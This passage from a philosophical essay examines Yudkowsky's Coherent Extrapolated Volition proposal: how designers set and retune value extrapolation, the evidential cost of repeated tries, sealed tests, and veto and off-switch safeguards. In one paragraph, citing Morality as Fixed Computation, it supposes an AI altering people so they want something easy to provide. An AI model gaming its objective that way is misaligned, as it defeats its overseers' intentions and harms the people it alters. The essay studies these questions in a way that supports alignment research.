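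In a second, harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but in fact he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a person who doesn't hate anyone. If he hated Steve less, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. To reach that answer, an AI has to predict how Fred's character would develop and let some of his wishes override others, whereas in the first case it only had to correct a mistake about a box.

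### The settings

Yudkowsky wants the AI to model people who know more, think faster, are more like the people they wish they were, and have "grown up farther together". He adds the last condition because people form their opinions with others, and someone who reflected alone in a padded cell might become a different person. The AI then looks for wishes that these improved people share. Like Rawls's original position, this is a hypothetical choice whose conditions a designer must set.

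| Setting | Yudkowsky's choice in 2004 | Another possible choice |
|---|---|---|
| Whose wishes count | Everyone alive at the start | Only the people who built the AI, or animals as well |
| What the AI adds | Knowledge, faster thinking, the character people wish they had, longer experience of one another | Knowledge alone |
| Which desires it ignores | Those a person would not want it to count | None |
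| How far it extrapolates | Far enough for people's wishes to agree, with still more distant selves mainly able to object | Only as far as people would readily accept today |
| How it handles disagreement | It weighs strength as well as numbers, and leaves a matter open where wishes conflict | A majority vote |
| Whether the answer can replace the procedure | Yes, even by shutting it down | No, the first version is permanent |
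| Who may inspect the answer | Perhaps one judge, who can only approve it or stop it | The programmers, who can revise the settings and try again |

He measures how far the AI has extrapolated by how hard it would be to explain the result to the person's present self. Fred would accept box B at once, so the distance is short. At a medium distance, the explanation would take long education and argument, and at a long distance Fred would find the result incomprehensible.

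Yudkowsky wanted our distant extrapolated selves to have more power to prevent things than to cause them. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that we would eventually value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

He also says that a confused, minor preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a clear, strong one held by 10 per cent. He gives no formula, but if each person in the larger group had a preference of strength 1 and each person in the smaller group had one of strength 8, the smaller group would win by 80 to 60. This is much like Hare's way of adding up preferences, and someone who rejected Hare's method could reject this one too. Where people's wishes don't converge, the AI does nothing. Arbital's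 *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on a wiki to which Yudkowsky contributed, gives the example that nearly everyone would want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, but they might never agree about pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings.

### Who gets a vote

Yudkowsky defends some of these settings without predicting what the AI would do. He considers giving each person a separate wish, with no collective decision. He objects that a group can later decide to split up, but separate individuals could not redesign the arrangement that separated them. This would be a good reason to start with a group even if the group then voted to split up.

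His argument for including everyone is similar. He imagines that members of al-Qaeda are programming the superintelligence and are sincerely afraid of getting it wrong. He asks what he would advise them to do, and takes that advice himself. Telling them to give up their religion would be pointless, but he could tell them to allow for the possibility that they are wrong and to extrapolate everybody's wishes instead of only their own. They would want him to do the same. He would also listen to general advice from someone who thinks he should own the world, but would first delete the man's name from it. Deleting the name acts as a thin veil of ignorance, because it prevents anyone from recommending himself.

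The same story shows how somebody might tune the distance of extrapolation to get the result they want. Yudkowsky expects the al-Qaeda programmers to recommend a medium distance, because they think that is far enough for everyone to see the truth of Islam. An atheist would be making the same mistake if he chose that distance because he expected everyone to have lost their faith by then.

The argument also doesn't settle who belongs to "everybody". Arbital gives three reasons for leaving out animals. First, if we ought to count their wishes, our extrapolated selves can decide to do so later. Second, extrapolated animals might want very strange things. Third, the programmers have no special reason to side with people who want animals to have votes, and the animals are not there to protest. Arbital acknowledges that the first two reasons would equally support leaving out everyone except the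 people who built the AI. The second also depends on the expected result, since it excludes animals for fear of what they would choose.

The third reason isn't entirely consistent either. Babies and isolated tribes can't protest, but the proposal includes them because ignoring them would seem unkind and might offend the babies' relatives. A commenter on the page imagines five people who want different rules. One would weight votes by people's present influence, and another would include everyone who has ever lived. The commenter points out that equal votes would sharply reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. The al-Qaeda argument is a good reason not to extrapolate only your own values, but it doesn't determine who else to include.

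### A bug or moral progress

The designers could look at the result of the extrapolation before they let the AI act on it. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks, who would be horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle and might change the procedure until the deaths came back. They could avoid this temptation by not looking, but then they might miss a fault that made the AI turn their world into paperclips. Arbital describes this as a tradeoff between safety and moral hazard, which here means the temptation to override the result with one's own opinions.

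Yudkowsky thinks an answer would shock us even if everything had gone well. He compares our position to that of Americans in 1800 looking at America in 2000. Some would be glad to see that slavery had ended, but even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage. So the designers couldn't tell from their horror alone whether the procedure was broken or working properly.

Developers who tune an AI's extrapolation of human values face a dilemma. If they adjust the settings until the answer looks acceptable, their present intuitions decide the answer, and the extrapolation can no longer correct those intuitions, which was the reason for doing it. But if they never check the answer, nobody catches errors in the extrapolation.

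Both dangers are plausible. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. They want designers to consider the argument that natural selection shaped some of our values in ways that make them untrustworthy. If designers check answers against those values, they may reject a correct answer because it conflicts with an untrustworthy value.

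On the other side, Arbital records a serious error that somebody found by working out what a proposal would lead to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed treating rival ethical theories like members of a parliament, who can each spend their limited influence on the issues they care about most. Applied to people, this would let a small group that cares strongly about animals protect them from a majority that cares little either way. But the members also need to know what happens if they fail to agree, and in Bostrom's original version each would have a random chance of becoming dictator.

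Thomas Cederborg noticed that choosing a dictator at random could be bad for most people even if only a few truly wanted to hurt everyone else. Suppose 99 per cent of people, as dictator, would create a world worth 1 to everybody, and the other 1 per cent would create one worth −100 to everybody but themselves. A person in the majority can then expect 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 from the draw, slightly less than from having nothing. The majority would therefore do better to hand over the whole future in return for a promise not to harm them. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject the random dictator. He also said that anyone who could not reliably spot the problem, potentially including himself, was not reliably clever enough to carry out the proposal.

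Rejecting the random dictator is tuning, because it changes a setting in response to the result. It is also debugging, because one reason for the change does not depend on the result. Nobody should gain bargaining power just by wanting to hurt people, and that would be true even if no such people existed.

The Greeks could ask the same question about their own corrections. If they find that their programmers modelled the wishes of farmers but accidentally left out soldiers, they should fix the omission whether or not doing so brings back the deaths in battle. But suppose the AI predicted that soldiers would want to live longer once they stopped believing that the gods reward a violent death. If the Greeks change that prediction without finding a mistake in it, they are only protecting their opinion.

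To tell these cases apart, designers have to see how the AI reached its answer, and both accounts of the proposal give reasons to be cautious about looking. Arbital warns that the simulated future might contain ideas that damage the mind of whoever reads them. Yudkowsky thought that people should invent their own philosophies, and that an AI would do harm by showing humanity its reasoning. If the AI had extrapolated a long way, the designers couldn't follow its reasoning anyway.

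### Whether idealising has a reason of its own

Designers would have less need to look at the answer if they could justify the settings beforehand. In *Why idealize?*, David Enoch (2005) raised a problem for philosophers who want to do this. They believe that something is valuable because we respond to it in a certain way, but they count only the responses we would have in better conditions. Enoch defends the objection in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, where he points out that such philosophers rarely count all of our actual responses.

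Someone with a good watch is a better person to ask for the time because her answer is more likely to be right. This is the natural reason to prefer better-placed judges, but it requires a fact for them to get right. A philosopher who thinks that ideal responses create value cannot also recommend them for detecting it. If he rejects our actual responses because they would wrongly make some cruel things valuable, he is using an opinion about what is valuable to design the procedure that was supposed to determine it.

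In 2004 Yudkowsky denied that an extrapolated volition has any moral authority and called the proposal his attempt "not to be a jerk", so Enoch's objection does not apply directly to his version. The objection does apply to Arbital's version, which identifies what is right with what an idealised self would want. On either version, a designer has to explain why she adds some improvements and not others.

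She has a good explanation for adding knowledge in a case like Fred's. He wanted the diamond, and chose box A only because he thought it held the diamond. That would be a reason to give him box B even if he planned to sell the diamond and spend the money on something foolish.

Joe Carlsmith argues in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) that correcting such mistakes is the easy part. In one of his harder cases, a woman enjoys the thought of a colleague failing and wishes she did not. Most people would say that her wish to be kinder should take priority over the cruel desire. But she has both desires, and Carlsmith asks why the first should have authority just because it is about the second.

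A teenager in a gang might pity his victims and be ashamed of it because he wishes he were ruthless. If the AI makes him more like the person he wishes he were, it removes the pity. A designer who applies the rule to the woman but not to the teenager is choosing when to apply it based on the result. Yudkowsky thought most people want to be better than they are, but he called his evidence for this worthless and took seriously the possibility that only 20 per cent of people care about being nice.

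### Choosing an ideal self

Carlsmith also asks what a person with all the relevant information would be like. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This version's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, which together compute something that no human has a concept for. When Carlsmith asks whether it is conscious, the closest short answer is no. He could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, but the galaxy-sized version warns him that this would be a terrible mistake.

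A person's ideal self may know better than he does, or it may have developed from him into someone with alien values. He can't settle this by finding out what is really valuable, because on the theory he is examining, the ideal self's attitudes determine what is valuable.

There may also be many possible ideal selves. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but turns altruists into egoists. An altruist has to decide whether her ideal self has read it. If she says yes, she may lose the values she cares about most, but otherwise she may be avoiding a better argument. Even the order in which someone reads the same books might affect which values he ends up with.

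Facts alone don't determine which ideal self a designer should use. For instance, they don't determine how much intuition a person should give up for a simpler theory. The designer could choose based on each person's present preferences, but these often conflict and may be mistaken. She could ask which procedure an ideal self would approve, but she would first need to know which ideal self to ask. Approval also isn't enough, because someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might well approve of the change.

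Yudkowsky saw this problem and tried to avoid the circle by starting from people's present judgments. The AI asks what definition of wisdom you would choose if you knew more and thought faster. It then asks that wiser version of you for another definition, and so on. He compares this to climbing a mountain from its foothills, and accepts that different starting definitions may settle in different places. This does not much bother him, as long as each place is a nice one to live in. That is sensible if we can recognise a nice place, but then we are relying on our present judgment again.

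The philosopher Alex Horne considers solving this kind of problem democratically or by something like trusteeship. He concludes that a person's actual self is completely free to choose which ideal self to give authority to. Carlsmith similarly holds that people can't always defer to the selves they would become and have to create themselves to some extent. This may be good advice for someone choosing a career, but a team that builds a superintelligence would be exercising that freedom for several billion other people.

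### What a pass is worth after many tries

Even designers with poor reasons for their settings might learn something from an acceptable answer, but how much depends on how many tries they had. Suppose a sound procedure gives an acceptable answer 90 per cent of the time and an unsound one 10 per cent of the time. If the designers fix the settings in advance, run the procedure once and get an acceptable answer, the result favours soundness by 9 to 1.

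Now suppose they may change the settings and try again, up to 20 tries in all, stopping at the first answer they like. Suppose also that the tries are independent and that changing the settings doesn't affect whether the procedure is sound. The chance that an unsound procedure fails every time is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent, so it passes about 88 per cent of the time.

| Tries | Sound procedure passes | Unsound procedure passes | Odds in favour of soundness |
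|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 9 to 1 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 27% | 3.7 to 1 |
| 12 | Nearly 100% | 72% | 1.4 to 1 |
| 16 | Nearly 100% | 81% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 88% | 1.1 to 1 |

Designers who initially gave the procedure a 50 per cent chance of being sound could be 90 per cent confident in it if it passed on the only try. If they know only that it passed at least once in 20 tries, they should be about 53 per cent confident, barely more than at the start.

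Yudkowsky thought programmers should get "at least three tries". He counted this as log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future, because that is the information needed to choose one of three options. Sixteen tries would give them four bits, and he thought they should be extremely reluctant to go that far. He called it gerrymandering to search through workable solutions for one that especially suits you.

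The calculation assumes that the changes do not affect whether the procedure is sound. If each try were a new design with its own chance of being sound, an acceptable answer would still favour that design being sound by 9 to 1, however many others had failed. But designers usually look at what went wrong and change the settings to get rid of it, so an unsound design becomes more likely to pass each time. Arbital makes this point about a project that needs a dozen attempts. The answer that finally passed would probably still have flaws, but it would be the first in which all of them were hidden.

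Using acceptability as the test has a further problem. A procedure that only repeated the designers' present opinions would pass every time, while a sound one passes only 90 per cent of the time because it sometimes corrects those opinions. A pass would therefore be slight evidence that the procedure only repeats their opinions rather than that it is sound.

Yudkowsky allows the AI to search for better settings, within limits. It may look only for settings under which people's wishes agree, it may try only a few, and a human judge must still check the answer. For instance, if wishes conflict at one distance of extrapolation, the AI could go further or change the order of its questions. If that failed too, it would have to stop. The output therefore affects the choice of settings, but only through whether people's wishes agree. This is safer than letting programmers pick an answer they like,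 but it isn't neutral, since a group may agree after 50 years of imagined growth on something most of its members would reject after five.

### Guarding against retuning

The best protection is to justify each setting before anyone sees an answer. Yudkowsky's reasons for including everyone and for starting with a group show that designers can sometimes do this. But an advance justification can still contain a mistake, as the random dictator argument did. Designers may also be able to roughly predict what a setting will produce without running it, like the al-Qaeda programmers choosing an extrapolation distance. Publishing the reasons early helps because people who expect a different result can then criticize those reasons.

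The designers could tune the procedure on half of their test cases and keep the rest sealed until they have finished. With the same figures as before, a sound procedure would pass three independent sealed cases about 73 per cent of the time, and an unsound one 0.1 per cent of the time. Passing all three would therefore favour soundness by 729 to 1, however much the designers had tuned on the other half. If the procedure fails and they retune it, they need new sealed cases.

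Such cases also need answers that don't come from the designers' own morals. The designers could record what a thousand people think about a proposed dam, let them hear a week of evidence, and record their views again. The AI would see only the first set of views and the evidence, and would have to predict the second set. Nobody would need to know whether the dam is a good idea to check the prediction. But this tests extrapolation over only a week, and there is no record of what humanity would think after a thousand years of reflection.

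Sealed cases would also help counter the habit of fixing failures one by one, which *Morality as Fixed Computation* criticises. Suppose an AI counts any future as good if people get what they want in it. It might alter people so that they strongly want something easy to provide. The designers could forbid that trick, but the AI would still be judging futures by a standard that people don't use, and might find another trick. A sealed case, which the designers had never seen, might expose this remaining fault.

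Publishing a record of changes takes little effort and can restore much of the evidential value that a pass loses when designers can retry. If outsiders know that the procedure passed on its first try, the result favours soundness by 9 to 1, even if the designers could have tried 19 more times. A failure followed by a pass favours neither side, and two failures followed by a pass count 9 to 1 against soundness. Yudkowsky kept a small record of this kind. While finishing the essay, he decided that his rules about how much influence to give people's shared wishes did not belong in the AI's starting instructions, because they made later improvements too hard. He left the rules in the essay with an explanation, so readers can judge his reason. A record can't stop designers from making bad changes, and it helps only if someone outside the project reads it.

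A veto would allow someone to reject the final answer without retuning the extrapolation. Yudkowsky suggests a "Last Judge", someone tolerant and broad-minded who looks at the predicted outcome and returns a single bit, 1 to approve it or 0 to veto it. He isn't sure such a judge is necessary, but he thinks the programmers are allowed to refuse to go ahead, though not to correct the answer. In his words, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." Arbital suggests preventing any information beyond that bit from reaching the programmers, and mentions putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0.

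If the project ends after one refusal, the judge can't select an answer that suits him, because he can only accept the one he is given or get nothing. But he still relies on his present intuitions and may be wrong. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the AI would give babies private worlds of their own, where they might never grow up to be human. The judge would see their weeping parents, read wise philosophical arguments in favour of the plan, and have to decide whether to shut it down. Yudkowsky doubts that he would get ten out of ten such questions right. And if the same team builds a new version after each refusal, the judge can steer the outcome by refusing versions until one suits him.

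The later account, Arbital's, gives a veto to the people who contributed to the project. It responds to the worry that most of humanity might, even after reflection, want a world in which they could own and hurt artificial people. In 2004 Yudkowsky admitted that something like this could happen but refused to change the settings to prevent it, because programmers who did that might as well abandon the whole idea. In Arbital's version, the AI extrapolates everyone's wishes and then asks whether the contributors, also extrapolated, could tolerate the result. If they could not, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out any part of a person's thinking that would ignore other people's welfare if given unchecked power. If the extrapolated contributors reject this result too, the AI shuts down.

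The output does feed back into the settings here, but the designers choose the only replacement before they see any output. Their reason for choosing it also doesn't depend on the result they fear. People who would happily impose their will on others have little ground to complain when others leave that part of them out. This is much better than unlimited retries, though the contributors are hardly neutral judges, and somebody has to decide who counts as a contributor.

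The veto is the only one of these protections that can stop a bad answer once it exists. It works best after the others, because a judge who knows the designers' reasons, the number of earlier tries and the results of sealed tests can base his decision on more than his own horror at the answer.

### When a machine acts on the equilibrium

A defender of tuning can reply that it is ordinary reflective equilibrium. Rawls allowed himself to revise the original position when he could not accept its results, and it would be odd to forbid designers from doing the same. Carlsmith says that someone who learns that the way of reflecting she relies on would make her give up something she deeply values may reasonably question that way of reflecting. The random dictator case shows that an unacceptable result can reveal a mistake, and a designer who would never change her settings would be treating them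 as infallible.

The defence works only if the designers sometimes revise their own moral opinions instead of the settings, as the gifted surgeon did when she gave up her claim to a high income. A team that had revised its procedure 20 times but never its moral opinions would have little reason to call the process reflective equilibrium.

Even a team that revised both would be in a different position from Rawls, whose readers could follow his argument and reject its conclusions, including the difference principle. The assistant in the tree-harvesting experiment followed one-sentence instructions, so participants knew what they were choosing. A superintelligence might act on conclusions that nobody could follow, and on behalf of people who never took part in the designers' reflection. It might also act before anyone could reject the result, and people who disagreed may have no way to avoid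 the effects.

Yudkowsky answers that the proposal includes a safeguard. If people would predictably be horrified later, the AI should change course now. But the AI has to predict that horror using the same extrapolation that might be faulty. If the Greeks' programmers had left the soldiers out of the extrapolation, the AI would also fail to predict the soldiers' objections.

Yudkowsky also accepts that the programmers must eventually make the last decision and set the AI irrevocably in motion. Until then they can stop, and reflection can continue. Rawls needed nine years to repair his account of liberty after Hart criticised it, but nobody lived under the faulty version in the meantime.
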